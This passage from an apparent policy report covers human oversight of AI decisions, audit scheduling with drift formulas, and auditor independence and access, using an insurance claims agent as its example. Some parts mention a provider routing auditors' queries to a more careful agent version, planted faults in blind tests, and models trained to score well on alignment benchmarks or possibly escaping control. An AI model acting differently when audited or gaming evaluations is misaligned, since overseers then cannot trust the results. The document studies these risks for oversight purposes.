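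The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation didn't improve accuracy further, which was then 48.8%, but it made people more confident.

One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research consistent with this, in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models, whereas cited sources could help them reject wrong answers. A handler reviewing the refusal of the leak claim would probably benefit more from a link to the plumber's exact words than from a well-written paragraph about gradual leaks.

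In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, then repeated their earlier analysis on them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding is encouraging but weak, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. It also doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes or just agreed more often with systems that were usually right.

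### Reviewing an agent's work

Someone who oversees an agent has to check a whole series of actions, often after the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. A new display listed the requirements of each task, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not differ meaningfully for such a small study (77%, compared with 73% using the ordinary log). When they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

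In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained defects that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

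Their vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for an insurer whose agent is right 98% of the time, because a handler would see about 49 correct settlements for every wrong one.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Specialists can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*,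 dermatologists kept their own correct diagnosis 86% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched to correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong. A rule that only urged reviewers to be more sceptical would make this under-reliance worse.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for agents, which are designed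 to work largely without human involvement.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they give false assurance because people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when the mistakes get through. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

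The experiments support much of Green's first claim. They provide less evidence on the second, because none of them tested whether an oversight duty led an organisation to adopt a worse system.

One reply is that bad oversight is a reason to design it better. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers can be effective if they have the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. The programming study provides some support for this. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had performed, although practice may also explain the improvement. Another reply is that a reviewer who catches 40% of severe errors is much better than no reviewer.

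That second reply depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. Suppose handlers reviewed all 10,000 of the agent's weekly settlements, caught 40% of the 200 mistakes, and overturned 1% of the correct settlements. They would correct 80 mistakes and create 98 new ones. To reduce the total number of mistakes, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.8% of the correct settlements. Review makes more sense if the insurer limits it to claims that handlers judge better than the agent does, or to claims where a severe error is possible, since preventing one may justify several needless reversals.

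Article 14 could be useful if regulators asked for evidence that overseers catch mistakes, not just that a person was present. The insurer could get this evidence by adding decisions it knows are wrong to the handlers' queue, and intercepting any they approve before they reach a customer. If handlers rejected 40 out of 100 such decisions, the true rate at which they catch mistakes would probably lie between 31% and 50%. The insurer should also measure how many correct decisions they overturn.

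### Whether reasons help people contest decisions

Researchers know much less about whether explanations help the people whom decisions affect. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a hypothetical loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But the study measured opinions about an imaginary case, so it can't show whether explanations lead people to contest real decisions or help them win.

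American health insurance provides some evidence from real decisions, though people rather than AI systems make many of them. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, must give specific reasons for refusing to approve treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals in 2023, although 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People may have appealed only their strongest cases, so the success rate doesn't mean that most refusals were wrong. The figures also don't show how many people would have appealed if insurers had given no reasons. But they do show that appeals can be rare even when patients have a right to reasons and most appeals succeed.

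An explanation might discourage a claimant with a good case from appealing. If fluent reasons make reviewers accept wrong advice, they may also make claimants accept wrong refusals. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason for the refusal letter to explain how to appeal. A regulator could also require insurers to report how many refused claimants appeal and how many win.

### Whether to require explanations at all

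*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has a long history of convincing theories that led to harmful treatments. London says regulators should demand careful evidence that a system works for a defined purpose. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also favors thorough validation. It argues that current explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model but can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map, for instance, shows which area of an image affected the model's output but not how the model used that area.

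Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, agrees that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable, but concludes instead that organisations should use models people can read when the stakes are high. She disputes that such models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based mainly on age and criminal record, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts.

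The experiments are most relevant to the claim that explanations protect individual decisions. The JAMA trial supports Ghassemi and her colleagues on heat maps, but the LSAT result suggests that their conclusion does not extend to every explanation that a reader can check. The experiments do not prove that validation is enough. Epic's published figures for its sepsis model came from validation studies, yet the model did much worse in many other hospitals.

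These results have little bearing on Rudin's proposal, because participants mostly saw explanations of models that nobody could read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested readable models by asking people to estimate apartment prices. People could predict the output of a simple, visible model more easily, but seeing its workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens the case for readable models as an aid to quick decisions, but it doesn't show that they are useless to an investigator with a week to study one.

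Researchers can find out whether a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one by testing both on the same data, without human reviewers. For the claims agent, the answer may be different for interpreting a plumber's report than for applying a written rule to the facts in it.

Others hold that organisations owe people reasons whether or not reasons improve accuracy. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made an early version of this argument in *Administrative Due Process* (1981). He criticised American courts for judging official procedures mainly by accuracy and cost, and neglecting the dignity of the people subject to them. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by adapting to the rules that govern them and by holding decision-makers to account.

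Researchers can test part of Vredenburgh's argument by checking whether claimants understand the reasons they receive and manage to use them. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on the results, because a claimant could still have a right to know why the insurer refused to pay for her floor even if every appeal failed. London could reply that claimants also have an interest in correct decisions, and that a less accurate system wrongs more of them. Experiments can show whether a particular system has to give up accuracy to provide reasons, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up.

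## Setting how often to audit

An audit describes a system only as it was when audited, so a regulator has to decide how long the findings remain valid and what should trigger a new audit. New York City uses a fixed schedule. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result serves as regulatory evidence for up to a year (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*). This is reasonable only if the tool changes little during that time.

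### Why findings expire

The claims agent can change after an audit even if the insurer does nothing, because its provider may replace the model or alter the safety filters and default settings around it. The insurer may also rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to a new database. Even if neither company changes anything, a flood can bring in a kind of claim that was rare in the audit.

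Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change a provider can make. In version drift, the model keeps its name but the provider changes how it runs. In product drift, the provider retires the model or uses its name for a different one. To see how each affects an audit, Facchini had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 model calls in total.

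Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The advantage it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage it gave French names over White American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single change was statistically reliable under the stricter test, which treated each founder's name as one observation and corrected for multiple comparisons. Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later and detected no further change in GPT-4.1.

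Newer models also favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way as older ones. Between DeepSeek's old model and its successor, the gap in how often elite and other founders received funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. But the gap in the average amount among funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

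The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across all five providers. A fault found in one model may therefore also appear in its replacement, because models trained on similar data can share a bias. But an insurer can't assume that a new model is free of a fault just because the old one was. This evidence comes from one task and one kind of bias, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data.

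Deployers can't count on providers to tell them when an audit has expired. Facchini found that stated notice periods for retiring models ranged from zero to six months, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model, though their documentation promised six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the responses showed that the model had changed.

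Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that rent their models:

1. Choose a version of the model that the provider promises not to change, if there is one, and log which version produced each response.
2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirection or a changed technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.
3. Audit the decision itself as well as the amount. For the claims agent, this means checking refusals as well as offers.
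4. Keep the audit's own instructions, versions and scoring rules, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

The first two routines depend on what the provider chooses to reveal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite universities a larger advantage in October than in September, although the model name in its responses was the same. Facchini ran each model only twice in 2026, so the difference may have been ordinary variation between runs.

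### Calculating the best interval

An insurer deciding how often to audit has to weigh the cost of each audit against the risk of relying on old information. Zhang and Esposito (2026) give a formula for this trade-off in *Reliability of AI Agents*. It applies to any repeated evaluation, whether by an outside auditor or the firm's own staff.

Suppose each evaluation costs c and the insurer repeats it every h weeks, at an average cost of c/h a week. Between evaluations, the agent's reliability moves away from the last measurement in random steps, and the variance of that movement grows by q each week. After s weeks, the variance of the insurer's error about its agent is therefore qs. Each unit of variance costs κ a week, because the insurer leaves real faults alone or pays for repairs it doesn't need. The loss runs at κqs a week by then, and averages κqh/2 over the whole interval. The total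 is:

cost per week = c/h + κqh/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to h, −c/h² + κq/2, equals zero. Solving for h gives the best interval:

h* = √(2c/(κq))

If an evaluation costs £20,000 and κq is £400 per week squared, the best interval is √(40,000/400), or 10 weeks. If the agent drifts four times as fast, the best interval falls to 5 weeks. Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the drift rate.

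Small departures from the best interval add little to the total cost. With the original figures, the total is £4,000 a week with audits every 10 weeks and about £4,140 with audits every 13 weeks, so a quarterly schedule would do nearly as well. A yearly schedule would cost about £10,800 a week, mostly from acting on outdated information. A regulator with only a rough estimate of drift can still rule out some intervals.

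The formula assumes that each evaluation measures reliability almost exactly. If the sample is small and the result is noisy, the best interval is somewhat shorter.

The best interval also depends on whose losses κ includes. The insurer will count its own, such as overpayments and complaints, but a claimant who is wrongly refused also loses money. If the harm to claimants is three times the insurer's own loss, the full value of κ is four times the insurer's figure, and the best interval falls from 10 weeks to 5. A regulator therefore has reason to require more frequent audits than a well-run insurer would choose.

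Zhang and Esposito also show that an evaluation has no value if its result can't change what the firm does. If the insurer can't alter the model, switch to another or give claims back to staff, it gains nothing from more frequent audits. The regulator would do better to require one of those options first.

### Measuring drift in a deployed agent

The drift rate q must be estimated from data. Zhang and Esposito did this for Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They used a checklist that included delays, interruptions and conversation structure.

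Scores depended more on who reviewed the interview than on its date. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another on the overall index, but flagged critical failures less often. Because the lower-scoring reviewer joined partway through, the raw average hardly changed over the five months. After adjusting for who scored each interview, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations.

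A regulator who changes auditors could mistake a stricter auditor for a worse agent. To prevent this, the old and new auditors should both mark some of the same claims. A single correction for strictness may not be enough, since the two reviewers of Zara agreed about frozen video but differed widely about how long a pause was acceptable.

Zhang and Esposito then asked how long a result stays useful after the last evaluation. Their answer is the time until uncertainty about the agent grows as large as a change the firm would care about:

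horizon = (D² − P₀)/q

Here D is the size of that change and P₀ is the variance left after the last evaluation. Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a software release. The horizon was about five weeks, but the 95% interval for the drift rate allows anything from 1 to 21 weeks. That range includes both monthly and quarterly audits, so these data don't show which is better. Zhang and Esposito didn't know the cost of a batch or of being wrong, so they didn't calculate a best audit interval for the firm.

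Zara's index also moved in a few steps, not smoothly as the formula assumes. The largest step came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release, and nothing in the firm's records explains it. The provider may have changed the underlying model, someone may have changed a setting without logging it, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. The five-week figure is therefore better treated as a warning about Zara than as a standard for other agents.

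Esposito is Chief Economist of micro1, according to micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) and his author page at Tech Policy Press, but the working paper doesn't mention this. The firm has an interest in evidence that its agent improved, although interview-related support tickets also fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones, which suggests that it did. The findings about unexplained changes and inconsistent reviewers are less flattering to the firm, which makes them somewhat easier to believe.

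### What a longer interval costs claimants

The effect of the audit interval is easier to see with a single sudden change. Suppose an update raises the claims agent's rate of wrong settlements from 2% to 3%, which adds 100 wrong settlements a week. If the update is equally likely to come at any time, it comes on average 26 weeks before the next yearly audit, and the agent settles about 2,600 extra claims wrongly before then. With quarterly audits, the average delay is 6.5 weeks, and the agent settles about 650 extra claims wrongly.

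These figures assume that the next audit detects the change. For a one-sided 5% test against the known rate of 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, the auditor needs:

n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,400 files

Checking these takes 350 hours at 15 minutes each. The audit still misses the change one time in five, and the errors then continue until at least the next audit. Accounting for these misses raises the average number of extra errors to about 3,900 with yearly audits and 975 with quarterly ones.

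Moving from yearly to quarterly audits adds 1,050 hours of checking a year. If one such change happens each year, that is about 22 minutes for every wrong settlement prevented, which seems worthwhile. If it happens once in five years, each prevented settlement takes nearly two hours. More audits also mean more false alarms. When nothing has changed, a 5% test produces a false alarm about every 20 years on a yearly schedule and every five years on a quarterly one.

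Frequent audits don't speed up repairs. At micro1, reviewers produced findings every two weeks, but the firm changed the live agent only three times in five months. If the claims agent's provider needs eight weeks to supply a fix, the agent will get another 800 claims wrong under either audit schedule unless staff take over the affected work.

Testing directly whether severe errors stay within the regulator's limit takes about 30,000 files, which is too many for a quarterly audit. Each quarter, auditors can instead rerun pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name, and check that the controls against severe errors still work.

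### Fixed, random and triggered audits

The calculations so far treat changes as accidents. Some firms will also break a rule deliberately if they expect to get away with it. In the economic theory of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, a firm that cares only about money complies if:

chance of inspection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose the regulator requires the insurer to have experienced handlers review certain refusals, and the insurer can save £10,000 a month by leaving those jobs unfilled. If the auditor always comes in June, the insurer can hire temporary reviewers for June. It has no chance of being inspected in any other month, so no penalty is large enough to deter it from leaving the jobs unfilled then. If there is a one-in-twelve chance of a visit every month, a penalty above £120,000 is enough. If auditors catch the breach on only 80% of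 visits, the penalty has to exceed £150,000.

Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, tested the effect of predictable visits in a randomised trial of street markets in 70 Chilean municipalities. They worked with the national fisheries service to enforce a ban on selling hake, an endangered fish, during its breeding month. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at random, and the researchers sent undercover shoppers to check whether vendors were still selling the fish.

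Random visits reduced the true availability of hake much more than predictable ones. Many vendors responded to enforcement by hiding their fish, or by keeping it on ice and claiming that it came from the legal season. More frequent inspections backfired, apparently because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner. A provider might similarly learn how to pass if an auditor tests the claims agent every month with the same cases, so a regulator that audits more often should also vary the test.

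Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak cite a similar response from Ecuador. When the tax authority there got better information about firms' revenue, the firms reported higher costs and paid about the same tax as before. Less predictable audit dates would not have helped, because the firms had moved their evasion to costs, which the authority checked less well.

Surprise matters less when auditing insurers than when inspecting fish stalls, because the claims agent leaves a file for every settlement, whereas a vendor who sells hake on Tuesday leaves nothing for an inspector to find on Friday. If software outside the agent keeps these files, an auditor who arrives on a known date can still choose files from any week of the year. Surprise matters more for checking things the files don't show, such as whether the reviewers are at their desks.

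Sampling files from the whole year discourages cheating between audits, but it can hide a recent change in the error rate. If the rate rose from 2% to 3% three months before a yearly audit, the average for the year would be only 2.25%. The auditor should also take a separate sample from recent weeks.

Random dates also have a drawback when nobody is cheating. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes an inspection plan in which the gaps between visits roughly follow an exponential distribution, so that the chance of a visit never depends on past visits. This removes the safe period after an audit but produces some very long gaps. With an average gap of 13 weeks, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the next audit is more than half a year away. The average wait between a change and the next audit is 13 weeks, twice as long as with fixed quarterly dates.

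| Schedule | Average delay after a change | Extra wrong settlements before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date each year | 26 weeks | 2,600 |
| Fixed date each quarter | 6.5 weeks | 650 |
| Random day within each quarter | 7.6 weeks | 760 |
| Fully random, 13 weeks apart on average | 13 weeks | 1,300 |
| Before a planned change takes effect | None | None |

The table assumes that the audit always detects the change. If so, a random day within each quarter seems the best of the scheduled options, since it keeps most of the surprise and adds little delay. An insurer audited early in the quarter would know it wouldn't be audited again until the next one, but the regulator can prevent this by making a few unannounced return visits.

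An audit before a planned change is better still, because it can catch an error before it affects customers. The reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for financial firms use a similar trigger, since some changes to an agent cancel its profile. Facchini would go further, tying repeat audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval and requiring providers to announce those changes.

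Zara's record is a good argument against relying on triggers alone. When Zhang and Esposito set aside the changes that came with releases, their estimate of the index's weekly drift rose slightly, because most of the movement had happened between releases. An auditor who came only after a logged change would have had no reason to come in late May. Requiring providers to announce changes would help, but scheduled audits would still be needed to detect shifts in the users and unrecorded changes to settings.

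Triggers can also be too sensitive. If every edit to the agent's instructions required an audit of 1,400 new files, the insurer would stop making small improvements or stop recording them. A workable rule could require a short standard test after every change. It would require a full audit only if the test shows a difference or if the change affects the model, the agent's power to pay, or the kinds of claims it handles.

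### Repeat audits under the EU AI Act

The AI Act combines scheduled and triggered checks. Annex VII requires periodic audits but sets no interval for them. A certificate for a stand-alone high-risk system lasts at most four years, and the provider must have the system reassessed to extend it. Four years is a long time for an AI agent, so the periodic audits between assessments are important.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count.

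Exempting planned changes from reassessment is a sensible way to avoid a full assessment after every minor update, but it gives providers a reason to describe those changes broadly. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems check their own conformity, so they make that decision themselves.

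The rule is hardest to apply when another company supplies the model that changes. The company responsible for the high-risk system must monitor it throughout its life, but Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model. That company may therefore need a new assessment without knowing it. These rules probably don't cover the insurer's household claims agent, so its national regulator would have to set the audit schedule.

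### The case for periodic audits

If an agent can change in a week, there is good reason not to rely on a year-old error rate. A yearly audit can still be useful, because much of what an auditor examines changes more slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the frequency of audits to the speed of change. The proposal concerns the companies that develop the most capable models. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in more auditing.

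*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast different findings lose their value. Its ratings are judgements based on professional standards and earlier research, not measurements, but they fit the proposal by Brundage and colleagues fairly well.

| What the auditor examines | How fast findings age, according to Gomez and colleagues | Frequency proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
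|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Once or twice a year |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging | At a moderate rate | Once or twice a year for security overall, continuous automated checks for settings |
| The model's behaviour | Quickly | A review after releases and serious incidents, continuous automated checks in between |

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change to these conditions would automatically downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. For the claims agent, the regulator could define one by its effects, such as raising the estimated error rate by half a percentage point or making the agent decide any two claims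 differently when only the claimant's name differs.

Periodic audits can also go deeper than quick ones. Gomez and colleagues explain that a formal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, while a rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. An auditor with that much time can follow a complaint from the claimant's first letter to the insurer's final response, and ask the staff involved why nobody noticed a pattern. Automated monitoring of the agent's actions would probably miss such a failure.

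Audits this deep are expensive for both the auditor and the company. Each one takes staff away from other work, some of which may be safety work. Gomez and colleagues note that formal audits more than once a year are rare even in high-risk industries, and suggest keeping more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. In many industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. The leading AI companies release a major model about every 110 days, so these intervals would often be too long for an AI model, and a yearly auditor could be three versions behind.

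A scheduled audit also catches problems that develop gradually. The insurer may make ten small changes to its agent in a year, none large enough to trigger a review, and end up with an agent that has far more power than the one the auditor first examined. An auditor who compares the agent with its original description each year can see the total change.

Even a stable governance system can work less well than its documents suggest. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed a known weakness that the attackers then used. The claims agent's auditor should therefore ask staff to stop a payment during the visit, and time them.

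## Choosing the auditor and the access, and what required audits have achieved

A well-timed audit can still fail if the insurer picks a lenient auditor, the provider withholds important records, the rule doesn't define a bad result, or nobody acts on one. A law that requires audits therefore has to settle who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what criteria apply, what the public learns, and what happens after a bad finding.

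### Who appoints and pays

In most markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes for repeat business a reason to report good news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission yearly audits since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. Audit firms couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of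 plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
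3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the repeat readings, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. They were also 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new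 ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories under the new rules then polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in a survey about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

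The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat visits. Without repeat visits, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. The trial also took place in one state, and its auditors measured physical quantities against numerical limits. It is therefore better evidence for audits that count errors than for audits that require a judgement about risk.

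An insurance regulator could adopt all of these measures. Each insurer would pay into a pool, the regulator would assign an auditor to each insurer's claims agent, and a second reviewer would recheck a fifth of the files. In the quarterly audit of 1,400 files, the second reviewer would recheck 280, adding 70 hours of work. Suppose 42 of the settlements are wrong and the auditor reports only 28, passing the other 14 as correct. The second reviewer has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of those 14 (1 − 0.8¹⁴). An honest auditor also misses some errors, so the regulator should look for a pattern over several audits before penalising anyone.

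Brundage and colleagues recommend weaker protections for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and for a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Gujarat's experience suggests that they should have given priority to changing how auditors are paid, since auditors there already faced rotation and the threat of losing their licence.

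An AI company can also employ its own auditors, who report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that this exposes fewer secrets but raises more doubts about independence. As a compromise, they propose a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. A board could rely on that arrangement to learn about its company's problems, but a regulator would still need an auditor the company can't promote or dismiss.

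### What each kind of access can show

The auditor of the claims agent might be able to send it test claims, read the insurer's records, or study the model itself. Each kind of access supports different conclusions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | Submit claims and compare the decisions | The agent makes certain errors, or makes them at no more than a certain rate on claims like these | Why it makes them, and whether real claimants get the same system |
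| Internal records | Read action logs, complaints, earlier test results and minutes, and interview staff | What the agent did to real claimants, what the insurer knew, and whether its controls worked | Whether the records are complete and honest |
| Model internals | Examine the model's parameters and internal activity, retrain copies of it, and inspect its training | What information the model can use, and whether it has tendencies that ordinary queries don't bring out | Whether those tendencies would affect decisions in use |

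An auditor who can only query the agent from outside can prove a fault much more easily than rule one out. If two claims differ only in the claimant's name and the agent repeatedly pays one and refuses the other, the auditor can report discrimination without further access. If 300 such pairs show no difference, the agent may still discriminate in fewer than 1% of cases, or only in a kind of claim the auditor didn't try. The provider could also route the auditor's queries to a more careful version of the agent.

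Records address that last problem, because the auditor can start from decisions the agent has already made. But the insurer keeps the records, so they may be incomplete. An auditor can find settlements missing from the agent's log by checking it against something the insurer doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments. An auditor can also use records to find tests that the company ran but chose not to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative results.

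Access to the model's internals is the most sensitive kind, and what it reveals is the hardest to interpret. Casper and colleagues argued for it in 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With the parameters, auditors can search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing at inputs, and can retrain a copy to test whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. But finding that a model represents a claimant's ethnicity internally doesn't show that it refuses claims because of ethnicity. The auditor would have to alter that representation and see whether the decisions change. Blind tests, in which auditors look for a fault that someone else planted, can measure how much each kind of access helps.

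Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body can obtain a high-risk system's trained model and parameters only by reasoned request, after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking conformity. This rule protects trade secrets, but an auditor who suspects a hidden fault may be unable to justify the request without first examining the parameters.

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

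They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the best. Level 2 requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but this would require technical methods that nobody has developed.

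The levels would stop a company from presenting a week of outside queries as a full investigation. But they measure confidence in the findings, so a company could reach a high level and still fail the audit. A regulator who accepts certificates should ask for both the level and the result.

Deeper access makes a model less secure, because attackers might target any auditor who can copy it. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can extract, or having them work in a secure room that data can't leave. For the insurer, such a room would also protect claimants' medical and financial details.

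### Criteria for a good or bad result

An auditor can compare a claims agent's settlements with policy terms and the regulator's limits, but an auditor of the most capable models may have little to compare its findings with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing such models is premature. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

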